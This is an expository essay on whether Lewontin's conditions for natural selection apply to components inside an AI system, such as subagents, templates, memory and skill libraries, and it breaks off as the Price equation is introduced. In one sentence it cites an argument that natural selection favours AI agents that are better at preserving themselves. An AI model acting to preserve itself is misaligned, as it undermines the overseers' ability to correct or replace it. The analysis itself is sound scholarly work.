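# Lewontin's conditions for natural selection applied to processes inside an AI system

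## The three conditions and the parts of an AI system they might apply to

Natural selection is the process by which a population changes because some kinds of individual survive or reproduce more than others and pass on the features that helped them do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) uses a herd of deer as its example. Swifter deer escape predators more often and leave more offspring, which tend to be swift as well, so the average deer gets faster over the generations. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for this process, variation, differential fitness and heritability, and argued that anything that meets them may evolve.

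A large AI system launches temporary workers, saves procedures that succeeded, keeps notes, and in some designs continues training while people use it. Some of its parts multiply and others disappear. Whether any of this is natural selection depends on whether Lewontin's conditions hold for the parts involved.

### Lewontin's principles of 1970

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, found three principles in Darwin's argument. First, individuals in a population have different "morphologies, physiologies, and behaviors". These observable features make up the phenotype, as distinct from the genes that help produce them. Second, different phenotypes have "different rates of survival and reproduction in different environments". This is differential fitness, where fitness means the expected contribution of an individual or a type to the later population. A stunted plant with a thousand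 seedlings is therefore fitter than a vigorous one with ten. Third, fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who also leave many. Lewontin wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary change while these three principles hold.

For inheritance, Lewontin required only a correlation between parent and offspring, whether it came from genes in the cell nucleus, material elsewhere in the cell, or culture. By the same reasoning, a text file that a program copies and edits could also produce this correlation.

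Natural selection does not require scarcity either. Darwin noted that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought even without a rival nearby, and Lewontin added the case of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, equal starting numbers become two to one after an hour and four to one after two hours, though neither strain has taken anything from the other. Selection can therefore occur among the parts of an AI system even when computing resources are plentiful.

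The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) also points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that variation does not have to be random. Selection can act on variants that already tend to be useful, although it may then explain less of the result. This matters for software, where a model or an engineer usually writes new variants with a purpose in mind.

Lewontin was just as broad about what could count as an individual. He wrote that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve", and his survey ranged from molecules to whole communities of species, including mitochondria and chromosomes inside organisms. He acknowledged that although much had been written about selection above and below the level of the organism, there was almost no direct verification of it.

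### Selection in a test tube

Molecules were the exception. RNA is a chain molecule related to DNA, and some viruses carry their genes in it. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) took RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and put it in a tube with the enzyme that copies it and the chemical building blocks it needs. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, where copying resumed. They made 74 such transfers, shortening the interval in stages to 5 minutes to favor the RNA that was copied fastest.

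In the tube, the RNA no longer had to build a virus, so long stretches of it were unnecessary. By the 74th transfer, the molecules had lost 83% of their original length. They took up building blocks 2.6 times as fast as the original RNA, and because each finished molecule was only 17% as long, they produced about 15 times as many new molecules in the same time. These molecules met Lewontin's conditions. Copying errors made them differ, shorter chains took less time to finish, and each chain served as the pattern for its own copies, so a shortened parent had shortened offspring. Lewontin contrasted this with the chemistry of the early Earth, where, according to the view current in 1970, complex molecules formed without any earlier molecule directing their assembly. He concluded that natural selection among those molecules was impossible because they had neither reproduction nor heredity.

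The figures Lewontin quoted come from a later experiment in the series. In *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) added an inhibitor, which slows copying and chemically resembles one of the building blocks. After 19 transfers with the inhibitor, they isolated a resistant strain. With the inhibitor present, the resistant strain doubled every 2.0 minutes and its parent strain every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minute. Lewontin described the parent strain as the wild type, but it had itself been selected in an earlier round, in which the experimenters kept one building block scarce.

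In twenty minutes of unchecked growth with the inhibitor, the resistant strain would multiply about a thousandfold and its parent about thirtyfold. Without the inhibitor, a mixture of the two would keep its proportions indefinitely. The molecules are the same in both tubes, so the difference in fitness depends on both the molecules and their environment, which is why Lewontin's second principle mentions environments.

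Godfrey-Smith treats the line between natural and artificial selection as having no theoretical importance within biology. If that is right, and it seems so for a question about mechanism, then the experiment is still an example of selection even though the experimenters chose the inhibitor and the timing, as breeders do. By the same reasoning, a part of an AI system can be under selection even when engineers or other programs do all the choosing.

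### What has to be heritable

Lewontin soon changed his third condition. The later version, usually cited as his 1980 formulation, has three conditions: members of a species vary; different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in remote generations; and the variation is partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents a very similar 1978 wording alongside the original. In both later versions, offspring inherit a trait, such as height, whereas in the 1970 version they inherit fitness itself.

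Godfrey-Smith uses a small example to show why the change was needed. Suppose that height is heritable and that the tall individuals in one generation have more offspring than the short ones. For instance, ten tall individuals have three offspring each and ten short ones have one each, all the same height as their parents, so the next generation has thirty tall members and ten short. Everyone in this new generation then has exactly two offspring. The children of successful parents do no better than anyone else's children, so fitness is not heritable. Under the 1970 wording, the conditions for selection were therefore never met. But the tall share of the population still rose from a half to three quarters, because height was heritable and the tall individuals in the first generation had more offspring.

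The same thing could easily happen in software. A set of instructions might spread during one month because it suited that month's tasks, and confer no advantage afterward. The 1970 wording does handle one kind of balanced population better than the 1980 wording, though both have counterexamples. The 1970 text also counts survival as part of fitness, while the 1980 text mentions only numbers of offspring.

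### A definition and a recipe

Statements like Lewontin's are usually meant to explain both what natural selection is and what will produce it. Godfrey-Smith separates these two questions with a comparison to pregnancy, since the conditions for being pregnant differ from those for becoming pregnant.

A recipe lists ingredients and predicts change from them. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives a very strict one, a model called the replicator dynamics. There are two types, A and B. All individuals reproduce at the same moment, copy themselves exactly and then die, and nobody enters the population or leaves it. If A makes up a fraction p of the population, and the two types have on average W_A and W_B offspring, then A's share in the next generation is

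p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B).

For the tall and short individuals above, p is ½, W_A is 3 and W_B is 1, so type A's share in the next generation is ¾. As long as both types are present and their average fitnesses differ, their shares must change. This follows from the assumptions, which hardly any real population satisfies. Lewontin relaxed them to allow imperfect inheritance, so his conditions cover far more cases, but a population can have variation, fitness differences and heredity and still not change.

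A definition starts from a change that has already happened. Godfrey-Smith defines evolution by natural selection roughly as change in a population due to variation among its members, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and offspring inherit it. Because the variation must cause the difference in reproduction, a type that spreads by luck does not meet this definition, though it can meet Lewontin's 1980 wording, which mentions only that variants leave different numbers of offspring.

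For an AI system, the two questions tend to come up at different times. An engineer designing the system needs the recipe to predict whether copying its parts in a particular way will lead to selection among them. An auditor who reads the logs a year later and notices that one style of routine has replaced the others needs the definition to judge whether this was selection, because chance or a change of policy by the developers could have had the same effect.

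According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that Lewontin's conditions don't specify what makes a collection of individuals a population. This rarely causes trouble with deer, but anyone applying the conditions inside an AI system has to decide what to count before asking whether it varies.

### The parts of an AI system

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the conditions to whole AI systems, treating each one as an individual. It argues that AI agents differ in their algorithms and data, that developers adapt them from previous versions, and that the ones that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves replace the others. Applying the conditions inside a single system is less common. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that many AI models are monolithic entities that cannot generate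 variation. That is a fair description of a single trained network, but it fits the systems that companies now build around such networks much less well.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe an extreme case in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked in parallel for some 88 hours in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried different formulations, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They reached a proposed solution, in which a singularity forms in finite time under smooth external forcing, then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in the proof checker Lean. Lo and Zhao write that the search resembles evolution, and it does in that the system generated variants and kept the good ones. But passing on a finding is not the same as having offspring, and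 it is far from obvious what would count as offspring among 10,000 agents reading one another's results.

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns during training. When a language model runs, it works on a context, which consists of its instructions, the task, and whatever it has read or written so far. Two runs with identical weights can behave quite differently because their contexts differ.

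A subagent is a running instance of a model that another part of the system, the orchestrator, launches for a task. The orchestrator also assigns the work and ends the subagents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which each subagent has its own context, handles one bounded job, returns its distilled findings and terminates. Anthropic's Claude Research product follows this layout, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, with a lead agent that plans a search and several specialized subagents that carry it out in parallel. In another arrangement, which Anthropic calls agent teams, the workers stay alive across many assignments and accumulate context.

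Other parts outlast any one task. A template is the stored set of instructions and settings from which the orchestrator launches a subagent, and it remains on disk after the subagent ends. Memory consists of entries, such as notes and findings, that the system writes and can read later. A skill library stores routines that worked before, such as scripts or written procedures, so that the system can reuse them. Some systems also use continual learning, updating the weights or the stored knowledge during use, with no end to training. "Subprocess" can serve as the general word for any part that someone might count as an individual, whether a running subagent, a routine, a memory entry or a group of weights.

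In a hypothetical example, a company leaves a research system running for years. Customers send it questions, such as who holds the important patents on a new battery chemistry. The orchestrator divides each question among subagents launched from written templates, one each for academic literature, industry reports, patent filings and news. This division of labor comes from Anthropic's example of research synthesis. Each subagent reads, returns what it found and ends. When a routine works, such as a script that extracts tables from scanned filings, the system stores it in the skill library, where later subagents can find it. The system also saves notes about sources in memory. Every week, a training run on the record of recent work updates the weights.

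Of the parts that might form a population under selection, the subagents look most like organisms because they start, work and end in large numbers. But the orchestrator launches each one from a file, and a subagent may leave behind only a report. Templates last much longer but may go unedited for months. A stored routine can persist for years, but it is unclear whether retrieving it counts as reproduction. The weights are a single set that each weekly update replaces, so any population there would have to consist of parts of the network.

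## What counts as an individual, a parent and an offspring inside one system

Lewontin's conditions refer to members of a population, parents and offspring, but a running program doesn't come with any of these already defined. Suppose the orchestrator in the research system launches seventeen subagents to search for battery patents. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances of one model in a similar case are one agent or seventeen. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, including around the weights, the single instance and the whole system around a model. A court and a user may well need different answers, and an analysis of natural selection needs a way of counting that identifies births, deaths and lines of descent.

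Godfrey-Smith uses "Darwinian population" for a collection whose members vary, reproduce and inherit in the way selection needs, and calls the members Darwinian individuals. They need not be organisms, and Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, applies the same test to genes, groups, artifacts and ideas. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* adds that the members must be causally connected, so notes on two companies' unrelated servers would not form one population. With software, the main difficulty is working out what would count as reproduction.

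### One aspen or 47,000

Botanists have long had trouble deciding what counts as an individual plant. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks growing from a single root system. Botanists call each trunk a ramet and the whole clone a genet. *The Pando Problem* uses the grove as an analogy for AI, where the thing a person talks to might be one conversation, the model behind all the conversations, or a family of models that keeps its name through updates.

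Several biologists have held that only the genet, the whole set of genetically identical growth, counts as an individual in evolution, so a new trunk is growth rather than reproduction. They reason that an oak is one individual and that an aspen grove differs from it only in having its connections underground. The biologist Daniel Janzen extended this to dandelions, whose asexual seeds are genetic copies of the parent plant. He described all the dandelions from one such line as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots". By that reasoning, seventeen subagents with identical weights are parts of one individual.

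Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replies that the rule fails for bacteria. Under it, a bacterium that divides without mutating would merely be growing, and a strain that spread through a dish because it tolerated a toxin would not be under selection. Clones are also only approximately identical, since mutations arise as cells divide, and distant parts of an aspen clone may have been diverging for thousands of years. If a strawberry's runners produce new plants that vary, differ in how many runners they make and pass on their differences, selection can act on them, whether or not anyone calls it reproduction. Godfrey-Smith concludes that to describe evolution we need only know "who came from who, and roughly where one begins and another ends".

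Shared weights therefore don't make the seventeen subagents one individual. A more important difference from Pando is how changes are inherited. A mutation in one stretch of aspen root passes into the trunks that grow from it. Subagents only read the weights, so nothing that happens inside one changes the weights the next one uses. The weekly training run changes the weights for every subagent at once. Any heritable difference between subagents must therefore lie in the template, in notes, or in settings such as which tools a subagent may use.

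*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) avoids the dispute by treating Pando as something that can adapt without a population or reproduction. Whether persistence can replace reproduction, however, is a question about fitness.

### Reproduction with outside help

In Godfrey-Smith's first approximation, reproduction happens when a new individual appears, specific earlier individuals are mainly responsible for it, and it is of broadly the same kind as they are. This excludes growth, things that appear without definite parents, and the making of artifacts. A subagent launched from a template looks a lot like an artifact, because the orchestrator that launches it and the template file are both different kinds of things from the subagent.

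It would be a mistake, though, to disqualify the subagent because something else does the work of making it. Godfrey-Smith recognizes three kinds of reproducer:

- A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, has its own machinery for reproducing.
- A collective reproducer, such as a human being, consists of parts that can themselves reproduce.
- A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus or a gene, depends on machinery outside itself.

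Something can evolve even if its reproduction is scaffolded, meaning that it depends on outside machinery to copy it. Spiegelman's RNA multiplied only with the enzyme that the experimenters supplied. Genes depend on outside machinery too, which Lewontin described as "a complex machinery of proteins that uses the genes as models for more genes". For templates, notes and routines in an AI system, the scaffold is the orchestrator and the file system.

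The philosopher James Griesemer sets a stricter standard, requiring offspring to be made from parts of their parents. Copied files would fail this standard. Retroviruses such as HIV would also fail it, even though they evolve, because the infected cell makes both the RNA and the proteins of each new particle. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* similarly argues that a genome assembled in a laboratory belongs to the lineage of the natural genome it was modeled on. If that is right, a template that an engineer retypes by hand is still the offspring of the original.

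Teams of subagents raise the question of whether a collective reproduces as a unit. Godfrey-Smith looks for a bottleneck (a narrow stage from which the whole develops afresh), a division between parts that found new collectives and parts that don't, and overall integration. The research system's four specialized subagents are fairly well integrated, and the same team recurs with every question, but the orchestrator assembles it each time from four separately stored templates. The team therefore recurs without reproducing as a unit, like the partnership Godfrey-Smith describes between acacia trees and the ants that live in them and guard them. That partnership forms again whenever new ants and new trees come together.

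### What the system copies and what does the work

Richard Dawkins argued in 1976 that only replicators, things that pass on their structure through many rounds of copying, can be units of selection. On his view, organisms in a sexual species don't qualify because each is unique and soon dies. Critics answered that selection acts on whole organisms and never on a gene by itself. The philosopher David Hull saw that the two sides were discussing different roles. In Hull's terms, a replicator passes on its structure largely intact, while an interactor deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, and this makes some replicators multiply more than others. With deer, the genes are the replicators and the deer are the interactors. Dawkins's term "vehicle" means roughly the same as "interactor".

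In the research system, the natural candidate for the replicator is the template, and the natural candidate for the interactor is the running subagent. The subagent processes the scanned filings and succeeds or fails, and the result may affect whether anyone keeps the template. This explains why subagents resemble organisms so much even though most of what could be inherited is stored in files.

Dawkins also distinguished germ-line replicators, which can have an endless line of descendants, from dead-end ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the DNA in a chicken's egg and the DNA in its wing. When the orchestrator launches a subagent, it copies the template's text into the subagent's context. That copy is normally a dead end, like the DNA in the wing, because it disappears when the subagent ends. A routine retrieved from the skill library is also a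 dead-end copy, unless the subagent saves a version back to the library.

*The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) argues that evolution does not require replicators, which Hull and Dawkins tended to treat as essential. The correlation between parents and offspring that Lewontin required can exist without them. A child in a sexual species, for instance, can differ a good deal from both parents. Godfrey-Smith also imagines an organism that uses DNA to build its proteins, breaks the DNA down, and later rebuilds it from the proteins. Variations pass to the next generation although no single structure lasts through the organism's whole life. Similarly, a subagent can read a terse memory entry, work from it, and write a new entry that is also terse but shares no sentence with the old one. Such copying need not be exact, and how faithful it must be is a question for the conditions of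 variation and inheritance.

### A test of parenthood

Natural selection does not require replicators, but Godfrey-Smith's definition of a copy is useful for finding parents. Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X was causally involved in producing Y in a way responsible for that similarity. A photocopy is a replicate of the original page, even though the page plays no active part in the copying. A child's thumb resembles a parent's thumb but is not a replicate of it, because the parent's thumb does not cause the resemblance. Someone who loses a thumb in an accident still has children with ordinary thumbs.

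This suggests a working test. Change one feature of the supposed parent, hold the orchestrator fixed, run the process again, and see whether the same feature changes in the supposed offspring. If P is the parent's value for the feature, O the offspring's, and S the fixed machinery, the test looks for

E[O | set P = a, S] > E[O | set P = b, S] whenever a > b,

where E is the average over repeated runs. The repetition is necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a tester makes one subagent write reports of 800 words and then, in a second set of runs, reports of 200. If its supposed offspring averages 500 words both times, the first subagent is not its parent as far as length is concerned.

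Holding the orchestrator fixed means keeping its weights, rules and other inputs the same. It may still respond to what the parent wrote, just as a cell's copying machinery responds to the gene it is copying. The offspring must also resemble the parent. A subagent that reports unreadable scans may cause the orchestrator to launch a text-recognition subagent, but that alone does not make it the new subagent's parent. The test is more lenient than Godfrey-Smith's definition in one respect, because it allows two parents to share responsibility for a feature.

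Launching subagents from a fixed template does not make one the parent of another. Suppose the orchestrator launches one patent subagent on Monday and another on Tuesday from the same file. They are very similar, and both differ from the news subagents, so an auditor who paired each subagent with its predecessor would find a strong correlation. But if Monday's subagent had picked up the habit of reading a patent's legal claims before its abstract, Tuesday's subagent would be unchanged. The two are alike because they came from the same file, not because one descends from the other.

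Changing the template changes both subagents, because the text in each one's context is copied from the template. The template therefore has offspring of a sort, but these copies are never copied themselves, so a thousand launches produce a thousand first-generation copies and no second generation.

The result is different if Monday's subagent leaves notes and the orchestrator puts them into Tuesday's context. Tuesday's subagent can then inherit the reading habit, but nothing that the notes omit. *How to Count AIs* points out that whoever copies an agent must choose between copying the weights, the weights with the system prompt (its standing instructions), or the whole conversation so far. The choice determines which features the copy inherits. A copy of the weights alone inherits nothing that set its parent apart from other subagents on the same model.

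It is debatable whether a subagent that leaves notes for a later one has reproduced. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause other proteins with the same sequence to take on their fold. Godfrey-Smith finds it very dubious to call this reproduction, because the second protein already existed and the "parent" is responsible only for its new shape. The later subagent would also have existed without the notes. It seems more natural to say that the notes had offspring, if a subagent rewrote them and passed them on.

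Parenthood can also become too diffuse to be useful. When 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, changing one agent's finding might have slightly altered the work of hundreds of others. Godfrey-Smith notes that the more causes contribute to a resemblance, the less true it is that any one of them produced it. The agents influenced one another but probably had no clear lineages.

### The candidates compared

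Each kind of subprocess has its own versions of birth, death and parenthood.

| Candidate | Birth | Death | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running subagent | The orchestrator launches it | It finishes, or the orchestrator ends it | None if the template is fixed; arguably an earlier subagent whose context or notes it starts with |
| Template | Someone saves an altered or exact copy beside the original | Someone deletes or overwrites it | The template that served as the model |
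| Memory entry | A subagent writes it | The system deletes or overwrites it | Any earlier entry that shaped it; none if it records a new observation |
| Stored routine | The system saves it in the skill library | The system removes it | The routine it adapts; none if a subagent wrote it from scratch |
| Group of weights | Some procedure copies the group to another place in the network | Training overwrites it, or an engineer removes it | The group that served as the model |

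Saving a copy of a template beside the original adds to the number of templates, while editing the original only changes it, much as a caterpillar changes into a butterfly. Godfrey-Smith makes this distinction for metamorphosis, in which one body replaces another and a "parent" can have only one "offspring". Without multiplication, fitness can differ only if some individuals leave no offspring, which keeps shrinking the population.

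The weekly update of the weights is also a replacement. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes AI systems that improve through retraining as having "persistence without descent", meaning that they can accumulate improvements without reproducing. Groups of weights would have births only if something in the training procedure copied them, and ordinary training adjusts each number in place.

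Templates, memory entries and routines are therefore the better candidates for individuals, if the system makes new ones from old ones and keeps both for a while. Running subagents qualify only if a new subagent starts from something that its predecessor acquired or changed.

### Finding the carriers of heredity in a record

A tester needs some idea of which parent to alter, but may not know where to look in a large system. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (van der Wijngaart, 2024) treats this as an inverse problem. The method starts from a record of which structures caused which, with labels such as "organism" and "mutation" removed, and searches for a family of structures that meets all four of these requirements: the structures multiply by copying, they have variants, different variants cause different products, and some of the copies are copied again. The last requirement would exclude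 the thousand subagents launched from one fixed template.

Van der Wijngaart tried the method on a simulator in which self-copying programs mutate on a grid of 36 cells. In one run, the search identified 17,133 events as copying, and 17,131 of them were copy steps according to the withheld labels. In a separate check, Van der Wijngaart replaced the programs of newborn organisms and replayed the run with the same schedule and controlled random draws. The time until the organism first divided matched the inserted program in 95.9% of 4,314 swaps. With the method frozen and 40 new random seeds, the match rate was 96.2% across 30,422 swaps, and the search found a candidate family in all 39 runs that had births.

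The preregistered test of the whole procedure nevertheless failed in two runs. Van der Wijngaart attributes this to how he had defined the reference family the results had to match. The experiments also don't establish how well the method rejects things that carry no heredity, which is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to search an AI system this way. With mutation switched off, the search among single instructions still returned a family of three, because the different instructions in the original program counted as variants of one another.

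The swaps also test only part of what parenthood requires. They show that an organism's program controls its behavior, but the evidence of descent comes from the causal links in the record. The simulator logged every step and could replay any of them. An orchestrator's logs may list launches, reads and writes but lack the detail needed for an exact replay, so an auditor would probably have to rely on repeated runs.

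### When a product of the system becomes part of what it passes on

A lineage can also produce a new component internally and then begin to inherit it. Rainey calls this an autogenic transition in individuality if parents reliably pass the component to offspring, so that the combination varies, reproduces and inherits as one. Most internal products don't lead to such a transition. A duplicated gene, for example, may change how a cell works but remains part of the same individual. Part of an individual can also start to evolve separately, as happened with transmissible cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils. Tumor cells escaped the controls of the body they arose in, and their descendants spread from animal to animal as Darwinian populations.

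The closest biological evidence for integration comes from microbes. Rainey cites experiments in which mutant cells that exploited simple groups could, under suitable conditions, help those groups propagate, somewhat as egg and sperm cells do for an animal. He is mainly interested in combinations of humans and AI, such as would arise if institutions gave every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, and he calls that analysis speculative. The criterion is general, though, and applies quite directly to software.

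A patent subagent wrote the script that extracts tables from scanned filings. While the script is in the shared skill library, subagents from every template can use it, so it is a tool in their common environment. If the orchestrator instead stores the script inside the patent template and copies the two together whenever it makes a new variant, changing the script in the parent template changes it in the offspring. Template and script are then inherited as a unit. If the company later sets up a second customer by duplicating the entire installation, the new system as a whole also inherits the script from the original. Rainey expects something similar of businesses, which vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines and accumulated knowledge were stored in portable AI systems, copying these into new settings could give the company descendants.

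Rainey calls the pattern of descent a parent–offspring map. In these examples, changing how the system makes copies is enough to change this map, even if the script stays the same. An earlier paper of his, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), argues that outside conditions can impose Darwinian properties on groups that lack them. An orchestrator could do this to the four-member research teams by starting each new team from the files of one successful team instead of from four separate templates. The successful team would then be the parent of the new teams.

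## Variation and inheritance: how different and how alike copies must be

When a computer copies a template byte for byte, the copies are almost always identical, because error correction catches nearly all of the bits that hardware faults occasionally flip. Exact copying supplies no variation, unlike the error-prone copying of Spiegelman's RNA, so the variation that natural selection requires has to come from somewhere else.

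New variation also has to keep arising. Suppose a system starts with five different templates, copies the successful ones exactly and never edits them. Selection can at most leave the best of the five. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the general result, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Without mutation, a population's average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, and it stops rising when only the fittest of the original types remain.

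### Where the differences come from

One source of variation is the randomness in how language models generate text. At each step, the model gives every candidate token (a word or a piece of one) a score, and the software draws a token with a probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is the temperature setting. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Near zero, it always takes the top token, which is known as greedy decoding. Even if the software takes the top token 95% of the time, it will do so at all of 100 steps in fewer than 1% of runs. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, note that hardware can also introduce variation.

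Contexts also diverge, for example when two patent subagents launched from the same template read different filings. Even a fixed instruction can have less effect as a context grows. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic or cold drifted toward their own default styles over 100 turns. The sarcastic ones became less adversarial and the cold ones warmer.

Deliberate rewriting is a third source of variation. An engineer edits a template, or the orchestrator asks a model for a better version, and in some systems subagents rewrite stored routines after using them. Training is also noisy, because two runs that present the same examples in different random orders end with slightly different weights. But the research system keeps only one set of weights, so this noise produces no variants to select from unless the company trains several candidates side by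 side.

Much of the variation among subagents has no evolutionary consequences, because whatever made one subagent succeed is lost when it ends, unless the system writes it into the template or into notes that later subagents read.

### Whether variation has to be random

Biologists call mutations random because they don't arise for their usefulness. An orchestrator that asks a model for a better template is requesting changes that do. Godfrey-Smith thinks selection can still act on such directed variation. Lewontin seems to have disagreed at one point, since *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* cites a 1999 article by him and Joseph Fracchia as one of the few summaries that require variation to be random.

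The psychologist Liane Gabora makes a related but more sweeping objection to theories of human culture in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution* (2011). She notes that organisms pass on almost none of the changes they acquire during their lives. For example, a rat that loses its tail still has offspring with tails. Darwin's theory explained how populations could change even though these acquired changes disappear. When offspring do receive acquired changes, these can accumulate orders of magnitude faster than inherited ones and overwhelm the effect of selection. Gabora concludes that natural selection works as an explanation only when acquired change is negligible, and that it never is in culture, because people rework ideas before passing them on.

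For Gabora, biology avoids this problem because organisms use their genetic code in two ways. Cells copy it without interpreting it, and they also interpret it to build a body. Similarly, the file system copies a template's text without interpreting it, while a running model reads the text and acts on it. If subagents have no permission to edit the template, whatever they learn is not passed on, much as a parent's tattoo is not inherited. A memory entry that every reader rewrites has no such protection. Gabora's full definition also requires the code to contain instructions for assembling the thing that carries it, and a template contains no instructions for building a language model. Still, templates and memory entries in the same system could differ in whether they pass on acquired changes.

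The disagreement is mostly about explanation. Suppose a model rewrites every template in a collection, raising each one's success rate by 8 percentage points. The system then copies the better templates more often, which raises the average by another 2 points. Gabora would consider natural selection the wrong framework here, while Godfrey-Smith could say that selection occurred and explains a fifth of the improvement. Godfrey-Smith seems right about the definition, because copying the better templates more often produced the last 2 points, whatever produced the first 8. Gabora's warning about proportions is still useful for AI systems. Harris similarly contrasts DNA mutations, which are small and roughly reversible, with AIs that design successors with little resemblance to themselves.

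### How much miscopying a type can survive

If copies differ too much from their originals, a good type disappears however many copies it leaves. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain this with two types. The better one has fitness w₁, and a fraction μ₁ of its offspring are mutants of the worse type. The worse type has fitness w₂ and loses a fraction μ₂ of its offspring to fatal mutations. What counts is how many offspring of its own type each one leaves, so the better type persists only if

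w₁(1 − μ₁) > w₂(1 − μ₂).

Now take a template with L instructions, and suppose that a model rewrites it for each new copy and garbles each instruction with probability u, independently of the others. A copy has all its instructions intact with probability (1 − u)^L. Let s′ be the template's fitness divided by its rivals' fitness. If a single garbled instruction destroys the whole advantage, and the rivals lose nothing in copying, the system keeps the intact type only if

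s′(1 − u)^L > 1.

Taking logarithms gives a maximum length of ln s′ / −ln(1 − u). For a template that leaves 1.5 times as many copies as its rivals, with a 1% chance of garbling each instruction, the limit is about 40 instructions. The left side of the condition is 1.003 at 40 instructions and 0.993 at 41. Reducing the error rate raises the limit much more than increasing the copying advantage does. Doubling the advantage to 3 raises the limit to 109 instructions, while cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it to 405.

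The chemist Manfred Eigen derived this kind of limit in 1971, and *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* discusses it as a restriction on the length of early genomes. The limit makes the origin of life puzzling, because long molecules need accurate copying, which depends on enzymes that only long molecules can encode. In an AI system, the limit applies when a model writes out each new version in its own words, but not when the system copies files exactly, because the error rate u is then practically zero.

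A type close to the limit is already rare. Under the same assumptions, the intact template settles at a share of (s′(1 − u)^L − 1)/(s′ − 1). With an advantage of 1.5 and a 1% chance of error per instruction, that is 45% of the population for a template of 20 instructions and less than 1% for one of 40. Bull and colleagues distinguish the loss of the best type from extinction, which happens only if no type can replace itself. Past the limit, the population consists of types that are less good but survive copying better. For example, a template that leaves three copies, 60% of them garbled, has 1.2 intact successors on average. It will be replaced by one that leaves only two copies but has 10% of them garbled, because that one averages 1.8. Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call the survival of the flattest.

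Most rewordings of an instruction keep its meaning, so treating every miscopy as ruinous is too harsh for text. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives a version of the formula in which a fraction λ of miscopies are harmless, so u is replaced with u(1 − λ). If half are harmless, the limit of 40 instructions becomes 80, and if nine in ten are, it becomes 405. For RNA, the gain is limited at plausible values of λ, but instructions in plain English may well tolerate more miscopying.

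Repair also matters, because the intact type never disappears entirely if garbled templates sometimes turn back into the original. Bull and colleagues find that very rare reversals barely change the result, but an orchestrator that keeps the original file can restore it at any time.

### Heritability as a slope

Many traits come in degrees, such as the length of a report or the number of times a subagent retries a failed step. For these it makes little sense to ask whether a copy is intact, and the useful question is how well the parent's value predicts the offspring's. Plot each parent's value z on the horizontal axis and the average value of its offspring, z′, on the vertical axis, and draw the straight line that fits the points best. Heritability is the slope of that line,

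h = Cov(z, z′) / Var(z).

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of one quantity tend to go with high values of the other. Var is the variance, which measures how spread out the parents are. With a slope of 1, templates that differ by 100 words have offspring that differ by 100 words on average. With a slope of ½, the offspring differ by 50 words on average, and with a slope of 0, the parent's length doesn't help predict the offspring's. Geneticists also define heritability as the share of a trait's variance that comes from genes. Godfrey-Smith prefers the slope for general purposes because using it requires no assumptions about the mechanism of inheritance, so it also works for text files.

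Offspring only need to resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation, so how alike copies must be depends on how much the population varies. A copying error of 50 words hardly matters if templates range from 100 to 2,000 words, but it hides nearly all the resemblance if they all have between 480 and 520.

The slope can even be negative. This would happen if an orchestrator overcorrected, instructing the next subagent to be brief after a long report and to give more detail after a short one. If long-winded subagents then had more successors, reports would on average get shorter. The response to selection would be predictable, but it would run opposite to the trait being selected, so no trait could build up. Godfrey-Smith suggests that such reversals may be common in culture. His definition of evolution by natural selection excludes them because he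 takes inheritance to mean similarity, not just predictability.

### The Price equation

A slope shows how parents' differences carry over, but not whether copying shifts everyone in the same direction. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, accounts for both. Harris gives a short derivation, and a version for individual parents goes as follows.

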